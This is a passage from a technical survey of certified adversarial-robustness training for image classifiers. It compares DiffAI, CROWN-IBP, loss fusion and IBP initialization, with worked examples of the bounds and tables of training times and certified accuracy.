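An unstable ReLU has no exact description of this kind, and DiffAI offers several rules for it. One common rule multiplies the neuron's expression by u/(u − l) and adds an uncorrelated error wide enough to cover the true function. In the two-neuron example, x₁ = 2 + η₁ and x₂ = 1 + η₂, so h₁ = 3 + η₁ + η₂ and h₂ = 1 + η₁ − η₂. The first neuron is active. For the second, l = −1 and u = 3, and the rule gives z₂ = 1.125 + 0.75η₁ − 0.75η₂ + 0.375β. The margin is then

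z₁ − z₂ + 1 = 2.875 + 0.25η₁ + 1.75η₂ − 0.375β

and lies in [0.5, 5.25]. The lower end matches the linear bound computed earlier, while intervals gave −1.

Every correlated error adds another set of numbers that DiffAI must pass through each layer. Tracking every input value of a CIFAR-10 image through one layer of 65,536 neurons would take about 40 gigabytes of memory for a batch of 50. DiffAI therefore lets the network's designer choose where to track correlations and how many to keep.

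### Correlation and decorrelation layers

The designer makes this choice by inserting abstract layers, which change the bounds but not the network's ordinary output. A correlation layer selects some neurons and turns each one's uncorrelated error into a new correlated error. This leaves the set of possible values unchanged at that layer, and any gain in precision comes in later layers.

Suppose neurons s and t have centre 0 and uncorrelated errors 2 and 0.1, and the next layer computes p = s + t and q = s − t. Both have radius 2.1, so interval arithmetic gives p − q a radius of 4.2. But p − q equals 2t, whose radius is 0.2. If a correlation layer first converts only the error of s to a correlated error, then p = 2η + 0.1β₁ and q = 2η + 0.1β₂. The η terms cancel in p − q, which leaves the correct radius of 0.2.

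CorrelateMax picks the k neurons with the largest upper bounds. CorrelateFixed picks k regularly spaced neurons, and CorrelateAll picks every neuron in the layer.

Decorrelation layers do the reverse to save time and memory. They remove some of the correlated errors and add their absolute values to each neuron's uncorrelated error. DecorrelateMin keeps the k correlated errors with the largest total size across the layer, and DecorrelateAll keeps none. Applying DecorrelateAll to p and q would restore the radius of 4.2.

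Mirman, Singh and Vechev combined these layers by hand. Their FewCombo arrangement for ResNet-Tiny, a 12-layer residual network, starts with 32 correlated errors at the input, keeps eight after the first layer and four after the first residual block, and drops the rest after the second block. It then adds ten new ones just before the fully connected layers. A second arrangement, ManyFixed, repeats pairs of correlation and decorrelation layers through most of the network.

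Every network also has a CorrelateAll layer before its final linear layer, so that the final layer adds no error. This is the only abstract layer in ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, so DiffAI trained them on plain interval bounds up to that point. The new abstract layers therefore can't explain how DiffAI scaled to networks of this size.

### Overflow and DeepLoss

Interval widths can grow exponentially with depth. In a 3 × 3 convolution over 64 channels, each neuron has 576 inputs. If the weights average 0.05 in absolute value, the layer multiplies the interval radius by about 29, or about 14 if the next ReLU halves the result. Even at the lower rate, a radius of 8/255 would exceed 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic, after 35 such layers. Neurons in the last convolutions of ResNet-34 have 4,608 inputs each, so the radius could overflow sooner in that network.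 Once the bounds overflow, the loss gives no useful gradient.

DeepLoss is an extra loss on the intervals of a middle layer, where the numbers are still finite. The output loss can't serve there, because a middle layer has no correct class whose lower bound should exceed the other upper bounds. DeepLoss instead encourages all the intervals to be narrow and separate. For neuron i with interval [lᵢ, uᵢ], let

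Aᵢ = the largest value of max(0, uⱼ − lᵢ) over neurons j with lⱼ ≤ lᵢ

Bᵢ = the largest value of max(0, uᵢ − lⱼ) over neurons j with uⱼ ≥ uᵢ

The loss is the average of (Aᵢ + Bᵢ)/2 over the layer. In a layer with the intervals [0, 10] and [4, 5], the first neuron has A = B = 10, and the second has A = 6 and B = 5 because its interval lies inside the first, so the loss is 7.75. If training shrinks the first interval to [0, 3], the intervals no longer overlap and the loss falls to 2, their average width.

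In one version of SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network with few skip connections, DeepLoss acts on 32,768 neurons. These form over a billion ordered pairs, so comparing every pair would be slow. Sorting and max-pooling avoid most of these comparisons. Training for that version gradually raises the weight of DeepLoss to 0.2 and switches it off at epoch 90. ResNet-Large, a wider residual network, uses two such losses. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 use none and depend on gradual changes in the training boxes to keep the bounds under control.

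### Boxes around sampled and attacked points

Mirman, Singh and Vechev wrote a small language for combining losses. It can express in one line the method of Gowal and colleagues, which mixes clean and interval losses and increases the weight of the interval loss along with the radius. Mirman and colleagues call this method Baseline. It worked on ResNet-Tiny but failed on SkipNet-18, where accuracy after 350 epochs was 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

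Inclusion sampling instead places a small box around a random point near the image. Early in training the boxes are tiny but their positions vary, so the network trains on points from the whole neighbourhood while its bounds are still too loose for a large box. The hope is that extending robustness to a larger radius is easier if the points around the image are already robust at a slightly smaller one.

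DiffAI trains ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 with a version in which the sampling region also grows. After a fraction s of the warmup, the program limits the allowed box to radius sε, draws a centre up to s(1 − s)ε from the image and builds a box of radius s²ε around it. Halfway through, with ε = 8/255, the centre lies within 2/255 of the image and the box has radius 2/255. At the end of the warmup, the box covers the full allowed region.

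Sampling made SkipNet-18 trainable. With a simpler version of it, the network reached 28.5% accuracy and 20.5% certified accuracy.

Several schemes also replace the clean image with an attacked one, so half of the final loss comes from adversarial training and half from interval bounds. Training uses five attack steps per batch for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-100, and none for ResNet-34.

ResNet-Large also uses an attack to set the shape of the box. The program finds an attacked image, reflects it through the original and takes the smallest box that contains both. If the attack moves one pixel value by +0.03 and another by −0.01, the box has radius 0.03 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The box is never larger than the full region, so its bounds are at least as tight. It can miss adversarial inputs, but the later verification covers the full region.

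### Sizes, times and certified accuracy

For each network, the table gives the scheme with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. All runs used RTX 2080 Ti cards, though the authors don't say whether each run used only one.

| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Attack steps per batch | Batch size | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
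| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 18 million | 1 | 50 | 303 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 15.6 million | 5 | 200 | 260 | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 15.6 million | 5 | 200 | 233 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 66 million | 5 | 50 | 527 | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 25 million | 0 | 200 | 176 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 748,000 | 5 | 50 | 727 | 36.4% | 21.9% |

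The published size tables disagree in places. The main table lists ResNet-18 with 15 million parameters, while the appendix table lists it with 18 million. The appendix table also uses the name ResNet-Large for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. A count from the published layer listings gives 15.6 million parameters for ResNet-18 and confirms the neuron counts of both networks.

DenseNet-100 has six neurons for every parameter, but this count includes some values more than once. Each new layer applies a ReLU to all the earlier outputs in its block, so the same value can be counted up to 17 times. Counting each value once gives about 1.4 million neurons, still more than ResNet-34 has. The authors describe the network as 4.5 times the size of any in earlier work, yet they put the earlier maximum at 230,000 neurons, which would make the full count, including repeats, about 20 times as large.

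Mirman, Singh and Vechev ran DiffAI's own hybrid zonotope verification method, which is incomplete, on all 10,000 test images. DenseNet-100 was too large even for this method, so they checked that network with intervals only. They don't report verification times.

The networks were later used to test other verifiers. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used SkipNet-18, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), Müller, Serre and colleagues reported proofs in about 34.5 milliseconds for a 34-layer residual network of about a million neurons.

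### The cost of attacks and abstract layers

ResNet-34 has 73% more neurons than ResNet-18, but an epoch takes 24% less time because its training scheme runs no attack. On SkipNet-18, an epoch took 102 seconds with sampled boxes alone and 260 seconds with a five-step attack as well, so each step added about 32 seconds. ResNet-18 is the same size as SkipNet-18 and uses the same batch size. Without its attack, an epoch would probably take around 75 seconds, which makes ResNet-34 a little more than twice as slow when neither network runs an attack. This is consistent with the convolutions, which need about 2.1 times as many multiplications per image in ResNet-34.

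The study includes no standard training times, but the time for one attack step is a rough substitute. An attack step takes about as long as a standard training batch, or slightly less because it needs no gradients for the weights. By this measure, training SkipNet-18 with sampled boxes alone takes about three times as long as standard training, and training it with the attack takes about eight times as long. The first figure agrees with the earlier estimate of 3T for interval training with a clean loss.

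These times are not very precise. The failed Baseline run on SkipNet-18 took 152 seconds per epoch, one and a half times as long as training with sampled boxes, although it involved no more work. The authors don't explain the difference.

For abstract layers, ResNet-Tiny provides a cleaner comparison, with the same batch size and 400 epochs in every run:

| Training scheme on ResNet-Tiny | Seconds per epoch, no extra layers | Certified accuracy | Seconds per epoch, FewCombo | Certified accuracy |
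|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around the image (Baseline) | 105 | 19.6% | 209 | 19.2% |
| Boxes around sampled points | 106 | 19.3% | 205 | 20.3% |
| Sampled boxes in a growing region | 107 | 19.2% | 206 | 20.7% |
| The same with a three-step attack | 161 | 19.2% | 267 | 20.4% |

FewCombo roughly doubles the time when there is no attack. It adds 1.0 to 1.5 points of certified accuracy with the sampled schemes and loses 0.4 points with Baseline. Each figure comes from a single run, so gains of this size could be partly due to chance.

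In a separate comparison with a one-step attack and 350 epochs, certified accuracy was 17.7% without extra abstract layers, 19.6% with FewCombo and 19.2% with ManyFixed, which adds more of these layers than FewCombo. ManyFixed also took longer to train, at 345 seconds per epoch against 220 for FewCombo. The authors suspect that its layers interfere with each other, because it places correlation layers directly before the decorrelation layers that determine which errors to keep.

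The best ResNet-Tiny result, 23.2%, came from ManyFixed. That run gave the interval loss a final weight of 0.35 instead of 0.5 and sampled points from a uniform distribution. With the same abstract layers and number of attack steps, certified accuracy rose by four points and ordinary accuracy by more than 11. Changes to the training loss apparently mattered more than the choice of abstract layers.

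On SkipNet-18, abstract layers and DeepLoss raised the time per epoch from 102 to 342 seconds, though the batch size also fell from 200 to 100. Ordinary accuracy rose by one percentage point, and certified accuracy fell from 20.5% to 18.5%.

Training takes about a day or more in total. SkipNet-18's 400 epochs at 260 seconds each take about 29 hours, close to the 28 hours for the 2018 residual network. The card used to train the 2018 network is unknown, so the two totals can't be used to compare their speed.

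The study gives no epoch counts for ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or DenseNet-100. The reproduction command in ETH SRI's *DiffAI v3*, the code's documentation, sets 420 epochs. At that length, training would take an estimated 27 hours for ResNet-18, about 21 for ResNet-34 and about 85 for DenseNet-100. The DenseNet-100 estimate is the least certain because the appendix table that the command follows doesn't list that network.

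### Larger networks certified fewer images

Mirman, Singh and Vechev conclude that their method trains provably robust networks ten times as large as those in earlier work. By neuron count, DenseNet-100 is about ten times as large as the earlier maximum they cite, but ResNet-34 is only about four times as large. The certified accuracies are less impressive. The best of the six residual networks reaches 23.2% on CIFAR-10, where a network that always predicts the same class would score 10%, since it is robust everywhere and correct on a tenth of the images.

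The appendix has results for plain networks on the same dataset at the same radius:

| Plain network | Neurons | ReLU layers | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 500 | 5 | 33.5% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| ConvSmall | 4,852 | 3 | 42.6% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| ConvMed | 6,244 | 3 | 43.6% | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| ConvBig | 62,464 | 6 | 46.0% | 34.2% | 25.2% |
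| TruncatedVGG | 197,120 | 5 | 45.9% | 34.4% | 27.0% |
| ConvLargeIBP | 229,576 | 6 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 27.2% |

ConvLargeIBP, the largest, certifies 27.2% of the test images, four points more than any of the residual networks. Even ConvSmall, with fewer than 5,000 neurons, has higher ordinary and certified accuracy than all the residual networks. The fully connected network, with only 500 neurons, comes within half a point of ResNet-34.

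Even among the plain networks, larger size adds little certified robustness. ConvLargeIBP has 47 times as many neurons as ConvSmall, and its certified robustness is 2.3 percentage points higher. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a network with 4,804 neurons reached 89.3%, while one with 175,816 reached 88.8%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The residual networks differed from one another in learning rate and loss schedule, and the appendix doesn't include the training settings for the plain networks. The training recipe may also have been weak, since the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 31.56% at this radius.

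A verifier with tighter bounds could have raised SkipNet-18's certified accuracy of 21.2% by at most 2.6 points. The network classified 23.8% of the images correctly under attack, and no valid verifier can certify more than that. The training had produced a network that misclassified most images even without an attack.

The 3.0% for ResNet-Large, by contrast, mostly reflects an unfinished run. The authors stopped training after 100 epochs and almost 15 hours because it was so slow. At 527 seconds per epoch, 400 epochs would have taken about 59 hours. According to the documentation from ETH SRI, the attack radius that sets the size of the boxes stays at zero for 30 epochs and then grows for another 150. At epoch 100 it had reached only 47% of its target, and the weight of the interval loss had risen to 0.21, short of its final 0.6. The authors then verified the network at the full radius of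 8/255.

### Short paths through deep networks

The authors were able to train ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 without the abstract layers they had designed for deep networks. They hypothesize that skip connections provide short routes from input to output, so training can first find a small provable network along these routes and then use the longer branches only where they don't loosen the bounds too much.

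According to the layer listings, the shortest path through ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 has seven layers, counting only those with weights, and the shortest through DenseNet-100 has four. ResNet-Large has a shortest path of ten layers because each of its skip connections contains a convolution. SkipNet-18 has only three skip connections, each bypassing one layer, so its shortest path has 17 layers. That 17-layer path contradicts the authors' description of ResNet-Large as the deepest certified network by shortest path.

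SkipNet-18 and ResNet-18 are a useful test of the hypothesis because they have the same number of neurons and attack steps, and nearly the same number of parameters. ResNet-18, which has a much shorter path, scores 1.1 points higher in certified accuracy and 3.9 points higher in ordinary accuracy. That fits the hypothesis, but the two sampling schedules also differed, and SkipNet-18 still trained successfully with almost no short path.

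A more direct test would be to set the long branches of a trained ResNet-34 to zero and verify the remaining network, but the authors report no such experiment. If most of the certified accuracy survived, the count of 967,000 neurons would greatly overstate the size of the network that training had made provable, and the similar results of the 500-neuron network would be less surprising.

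## Loss fusion: linear-bound training without a cost per class

DiffAI could train ResNet-34 because it used plain intervals in all but the last layer, while Wong and colleagues kept linear bounds throughout and used random estimates to reduce the computation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, 2019) combined the two approaches in CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output, but its running time grows with the number of classes. Xu, Shi and colleagues (*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, 2020) removed that dependence with loss fusion, which they built into the open-source library auto_LiRPA. They also timed standard training on the same graphics cards, which the 2018 and 2019 studies of residual networks had not done.

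### Intervals inside, linear bounds at the output

CROWN-IBP takes the limits l and u for every hidden neuron from an ordinary IBP pass, then sends coefficients back from the margins to the input, as Wong and colleagues do. It also uses their upper line for an unstable ReLU. The lower line, z ≥ αh, can have any slope α from 0 to 1, and CROWN uses 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise.

Interval bounds are too wide after a skip connection, but the backward pass can recover much of the lost precision. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], a block computes y = x − 0.5x, and the next neuron is z = ReLU(y + 1). The ReLU's input lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the neuron is active and a full linear analysis gives the exact range of z, also [0.5, 1.5]. IBP puts y in [−1.5, 1.5], so CROWN-IBP treats the neuron as unstable, with input bounds l = −0.5 and u = 2.5. The upper line gives z ≤ 0.833(y + 1.5) = 0.417x +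 1.25, which is at most 1.67, and the lower line gives z ≥ 0.5. CROWN-IBP therefore bounds z within [0.5, 1.67], while IBP alone gives [0, 2.5].

During training, the program mixes the two lower bounds on each margin:

m ≥ β × (linear bound) + (1 − β) × (interval bound)

For a target radius of 8/255, β falls from 1 to 0 as the training radius grows, so training ends on pure IBP. The linear bounds help most at the start, when the interval bounds are very loose. Zhang and colleagues suspect, as Wong and colleagues did, that training on linear bounds to the end restricts the weights too much. In a small MNIST network trained with the 2018 method, the norm of one layer's weights eventually shrank while the verified error rose. For 2/255, where linear bounds had done better than intervals, Zhang and colleagues left β at 1.

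For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used the plain convolutional network with 230,000 neurons from Gowal and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached a verified error of 66.94%, compared with 70.81% for the best of their own IBP runs. At 2/255 it reached 46.03%, almost the same as the 46.11% of the 2018 residual network. Gowal and colleagues had published a verified error of 68.44% for IBP at 8/255, but that result depended on an additional PGD loss. Zhang and colleagues asked the original team about it and reported that the verified error without that loss was 73.52%.

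The final verification at 8/255 also uses intervals, because a linear verifier can do worse on a network trained this way. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, the verified error was 73.34% with interval bounds and 82.68% with CROWN. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to how CROWN chooses the lower line for each unstable neuron. If l = −1 and u = 3, a lower line of slope 1 allows the output z to be −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative. If the lower line has slope 0 for every unstable neuron, linear bounds are provably at least as tight as interval bounds.

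### One row of coefficients per class

To bound a neuron, the backward pass carries a row of coefficients from that neuron to the input, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. In a network with K classes and L layers of n neurons each, a forward pass takes about Ln² multiplications. The costs are then of the order of

full backward analysis: Ln² × (Ln + K)

CROWN-IBP: Ln² × K, plus two forward passes for the intervals

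The factor Ln + K is N, the number of neurons to bound, and each neuron needs its own row. CROWN-IBP needs only one row per class (strictly K − 1 rows, since the correct class has no margin over itself).

The full analysis is impractical even on small networks. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a four-layer convolutional network. On one RTX 2080 Ti card, Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network in 23 minutes with IBP, 69 minutes with CROWN-IBP and 14.2 hours with the random projections of Wong and colleagues. Training the 230,000-neuron network on four such cards took 11.2 hours with IBP and 25.4 hours with CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP took about twice as long as IBP on this network, rather than the ten times that ten classes would suggest, partly because it computes linear bounds only while the radius is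 growing and partly because it makes better use of the graphics card.

With more classes, the factor becomes too large to be practical. Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, has 200 classes, and ImageNet scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels has 1,000. The table shows the difference for a network with 107,496 hidden neurons, the size of the 2018 residual network. The time estimates count two passes for IBP plus one per row, and assume that the gradient computation grows in proportion. The memory column covers the coefficients of one layer of 65,536 neurons for a batch of 100 images, at four bytes per number.

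| Classes | Rows, full backward analysis | Rows, CROWN-IBP | Rows, loss fusion | Batch time, CROWN-IBP | Batch time, loss fusion | Coefficient memory, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107,506 | 10 | 1 | 12T | 3T | 0.26 GB |
| 200 | 107,696 | 200 | 1 | 202T | 3T | 5.2 GB |
| 1,000 | 108,496 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,002T | 3T | 26 GB |

With loss fusion, the same coefficients take 0.03 GB for any number of classes.

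### Bounding the loss directly

Training needs only one number per image, the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this number is

L = log S, where S = exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂) + … + exp(−m_K)

Here mᵢ is the margin over class i, and the correct class contributes exp(0) = 1. CROWN-IBP finds a lower bound for each margin separately and inserts all of them into this formula. Loss fusion instead treats S as the output of the network. The exponential curves upwards, so a straight line joining the two ends of its graph lies above it, as the upper line does for a ReLU. Replacing each exponential with such a line gives an upper bound on S that is linear in the scores, so only a single row of coefficients has to be propagated back to the input. The logarithm of the resulting upper bound on S is an upper bound on the loss.

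Take a network with three classes whose two margins are 1 + x and 1 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 0, so separate bounds give a loss of log(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.10. No single x makes both margins 0, however. In loss fusion, both exponents lie in [−2, 0], where the line above the exponential is exp(v) ≤ 1 + 0.432v. Adding the two lines and the 1 for the correct class gives

S ≤ 1 + [1 − 0.432(1 + x)] + [1 − 0.432(1 − x)] = 2.135

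The terms in x cancel, leaving an upper bound on the loss of log 2.135 = 0.76. This is the true maximum, reached at x = 1 and x = −1. The calculation uses one row instead of two and gives a tighter bound.

Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser if both methods start from the same limits on the margins. In practice the limits differ, because loss fusion takes them from IBP, whereas CROWN-IBP computes them with the linear pass that fusion is meant to avoid. If IBP had put both exponents in [−4, 2], the fused bound on the loss would have been 2.13, almost twice the 1.10 from separate bounds. Fusion always saves computation when there are many classes, but any gain in tightness depends on how tight the interval bounds are.

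### Skip connections in a computation graph

Earlier programs for linear bounds needed separate code for each kind of network. The library auto_LiRPA reads a PyTorch model as a computation graph, in which each node is an input, a set of weights or an operation, and each edge carries one node's result to another. Each type of operation has a rule that turns the coefficients on its result into coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. These rules are similar to the dual layers of Wong and colleagues. The library applies them backwards from the output.

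A skip connection is then an ordinary addition node. In y = x + g(x), coefficients reach x both directly and through g, and the library has to add them together before it goes further back. It therefore counts the later nodes still to be processed for each node, and processes x only when x's count reaches zero.

The order matters for both speed and precision. A program that continued from x each time a coefficient arrived would follow every path separately. Each residual block doubles the number of paths, so ten blocks in a row would have 1,024. The program can also lose precision because coefficients with opposite signs don't cancel before it continues. If x comes from an unstable ReLU and the two coefficients are 1 and −0.5, separate processing uses the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second, while their sum, 0.5, needs only the lower line. DenseNet requires the same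 bookkeeping for more connections because each layer's output goes to all later layers in the block.

The library supports any graph whose operations it has rules for, so Xu and colleagues could also train text classifiers, including a Transformer. The verifier αβ-CROWN was later built on the same library.

### Time and memory compared with standard training

Xu and colleagues timed the training of four networks on four GTX 1080 Ti cards with 44 GB of memory in total. The networks were a plain seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, a WideResNet (few but wide residual blocks), a ResNeXt (residual blocks with parallel branches), and a DenseNet. The table gives seconds per epoch, with the ratio to standard training in brackets. All methods used batches of 256 images on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny-ImageNet.

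| Dataset and network | Standard | IBP | Linear bounds without fusion | Linear bounds with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 11.89 | 22.23 (1.87) | 56.05 (4.71) | 33.40 (2.81) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 22.07 | 54.40 (2.46) | out of memory | 90.79 (4.11) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 19.39 | 43.65 (2.25) | out of memory | 74.78 (3.86) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 14.78 | 32.44 (2.19) | 132.70 (8.98) | 55.84 (3.78) |
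| Tiny-ImageNet, plain | 56.70 | 112.09 (1.98) | out of memory | 163.29 (2.88) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 135.17 | 318.77 (2.36) | out of memory | 513.96 (3.80) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 133.11 | 407.74 (3.06) | out of memory | 635.50 (4.77) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 92.63 | 191.34 (2.07) | out of memory | 337.83 (3.65) |

These ratios come from the published seconds. The paper prints 2.55 for IBP on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, which looks like a misprint for 2.25.

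With fusion, linear-bound training takes 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as standard training on the plain network, close to the estimate of 3T. On the three networks with skip connections, it takes 3.7 to 4.8 times as long. The ratio hardly changes between 10 and 200 classes, except on the WideResNet, which was much wider in the Tiny-ImageNet runs. IBP's ratio also rises on that network, so the number of classes probably doesn't explain the increase.

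Memory use, in gigabytes over all four cards, follows a similar pattern:

| Dataset and network | Standard | IBP | Without fusion | With fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 4.42 | 7.06 | 20.52 | 10.34 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 6.58 | 16.78 | out of memory | 27.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 7.18 | 13.50 | out of memory | 21.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 4.74 | 11.34 | 43.68 | 18.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, plain | 4.22 | 7.12 | out of memory | 10.57 |
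| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 8.55 | 20.55 | out of memory | 34.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 10.91 | 24.05 | out of memory | 39.08 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 4.31 | 7.05 | out of memory | 11.66 |

Without loss fusion, ResNeXt barely fitted in GPU memory for CIFAR-10, and none of the networks fitted for Tiny-ImageNet. Even with fusion, the larger networks need about four times as much memory as standard training.

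A fixed batch size favors the certified methods, because standard training could use its spare memory for larger batches. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran each method with the largest batch that fit in memory. This raised the ratio with fusion to between 3.7 and 8.1 on CIFAR-10, and to between 4.4 and 9.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. DenseNet had the highest ratio on both datasets.

This second comparison also directly shows the added training time per class. Without fusion, the plain network and ResNeXt could train on Tiny-ImageNet in batches of 12, and took 196 and 259 times as long as standard training. The estimate for 200 classes was 202T, although the small batches must account for part of the slowdown. DenseNet and WideResNet ran out of memory even with one image per card. Fusion made training 44 and 47 times faster for the first two networks, a large gain but less than the two orders of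 magnitude the paper claims.

### Residual networks against the plain network

The errors below are for a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet. Interval bounds supplied the final certificates for every network.

| Dataset and network | Verified error, IBP training | Verified error, fusion | Standard error, fusion | Error under attack, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 69.56% | 66.62% | 53.71% | 64.31% |
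| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 69.59% | 67.57% | 56.03% | 65.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 70.04% | 67.77% | 53.89% | 64.42% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 70.41% | 68.25% | 53.85% | 64.16% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, plain | 87.96% | 87.31% | 78.42% | 80.96% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 86.87% | 85.44% | 77.96% | 80.52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 85.15% | 84.14% | 72.18% | 79.48% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 87.70% | 86.95% | 78.58% | 79.80% |

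On CIFAR-10, the plain network had the lowest verified error, by 1.0 to 1.6 points, and was the fastest to train. Its verified error of 66.62% was the paper's state-of-the-art result. On Tiny-ImageNet, the three networks with skip connections beat it by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The WideResNet did so even when trained with IBP alone, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice of bounds on this dataset, but its epochs took almost four times as long as the plain network's.

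The attack results suggest a reason for the ranking on CIFAR-10. ResNeXt has a slightly lower error under attack than the plain network, but its verified error is 4.1 points above its attack error, compared with 2.3 points for the plain network. Interval bounds may lose more precision at the skip connections. If so, a tighter verifier could certify more images and perhaps reverse the ranking, although differences of about a point between single published figures could also be due to chance.

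None of these networks is very deep. The WideResNet has three residual blocks with six convolutions in total, and the plain network has five convolutions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about skip connections and width than about networks as deep as a ResNet-34.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2,000 epochs. The first 200 used only clean images, the next 800 used linear bounds while the radius grew, and the rest used IBP. (The paper lists 1,100 epochs for this last phase, which would bring the total to 2,100.) At the measured speeds, 2,000 epochs take about 14 hours for the plain network, 22 for ResNeXt, 30 for WideResNet and 37 for DenseNet, each on four GPUs. Replacing the linear bounds with IBP would save only 17% to 23% of that time, because less than half of the epochs use linear bounds.

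Training on Tiny-ImageNet took 800 epochs, or at least four and a half days for the WideResNet. For downscaled ImageNet, Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet for 240 epochs and reached a verified error of 91.27% at 1/255, compared with 93.87% for the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues. Loss fusion had made linear bounds practical for 1,000 classes, but training schedules stayed long until Shi and colleagues cut them to 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on Tiny-ImageNet.

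## Cutting the number of epochs with a shorter warmup

With loss fusion, a certified batch took roughly three to five times as long as a standard one, so the biggest remaining source of training time was the number of epochs. Shi and colleagues studied why training with plain interval bounds needed so many epochs. They found that the intervals explode in an untrained network and that training then tends to make neurons permanently inactive. With remedies for both problems, they trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in 160 epochs, or about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. Its verified error was lower than earlier convolutional networks had reached in 2,000 epochs or more.

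### What the long warmup did

Certified training usually has three phases. The perturbation radius is zero in the first, grows in the second and stays at its target in the third. The first two phases make up the warmup. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 900 epochs of warmup out of 2,000, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,920 out of 3,200. Shi and colleagues count 100 epochs at zero radius in the 2,000-epoch schedule rather than 200, which makes its phases add up correctly.

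With a short warmup, training could diverge or get stuck on a useless solution. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long warmup was in effect a slow search for better starting weights, which could instead be calculated directly.

### Interval growth in an untrained network

An affine layer multiplies the interval widths by |W|. At the start of training the weights are random, so in a layer with n inputs per neuron the average width grows by a factor of n × E|W|, where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

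The ReLU then halves the average width. Starting weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so an interval such as [−1, 3] is as likely as its mirror image, [−3, 1]. The ReLU turns the first into [0, 3] and the second into [0, 1]. The new widths add up to 4, the width of each original interval, so the average is half of that. The same holds for any interval and its mirror image. From one affine layer to the next, the average width therefore grows by

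gain = (n/2) × E|W|

A gain of 1 keeps the intervals stable. Most certified training had borrowed its starting weights from standard training, which chooses them to keep the network's ordinary values stable. Shi and colleagues analyse a version of Xavier initialization that draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. The weights' average absolute value is 1/(2√n), which gives a gain of √n/4.

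Shi and colleagues measured the gains in the table over 100 random trials. Each neuron in a 3 × 3 convolution has 27 inputs with three colour channels, 576 with 64 channels and 1,152 with 128. The last column is for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs.

| Starting weights | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
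| Kaiming, Gaussian | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| IBP initialization | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gains multiply across layers, so in the seven-layer network without batch normalization, Xavier weights would widen the average interval by a factor of about 117,000 between the first hidden layer and the last.

IBP initialization, the proposed replacement, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π), so setting the gain to 1 gives

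σ = √(2π)/n

For the layer with 32,768 inputs, σ is about 0.00008, roughly one fortieth of the standard deviation under Xavier initialization.

Such small weights also shrink the ordinary values. By the usual variance calculation for ReLU networks, typical values fall by a factor of about 14 in each layer with 576 inputs, while the interval widths stay the same. Under Xavier initialization, the widths grow sixfold and typical values fall by a factor of about 2.4. In both cases, the intervals widen about 14 or 15 times per layer relative to the values they enclose. IBP initialization therefore prevents huge numbers in the loss but barely changes how loose the bounds are.

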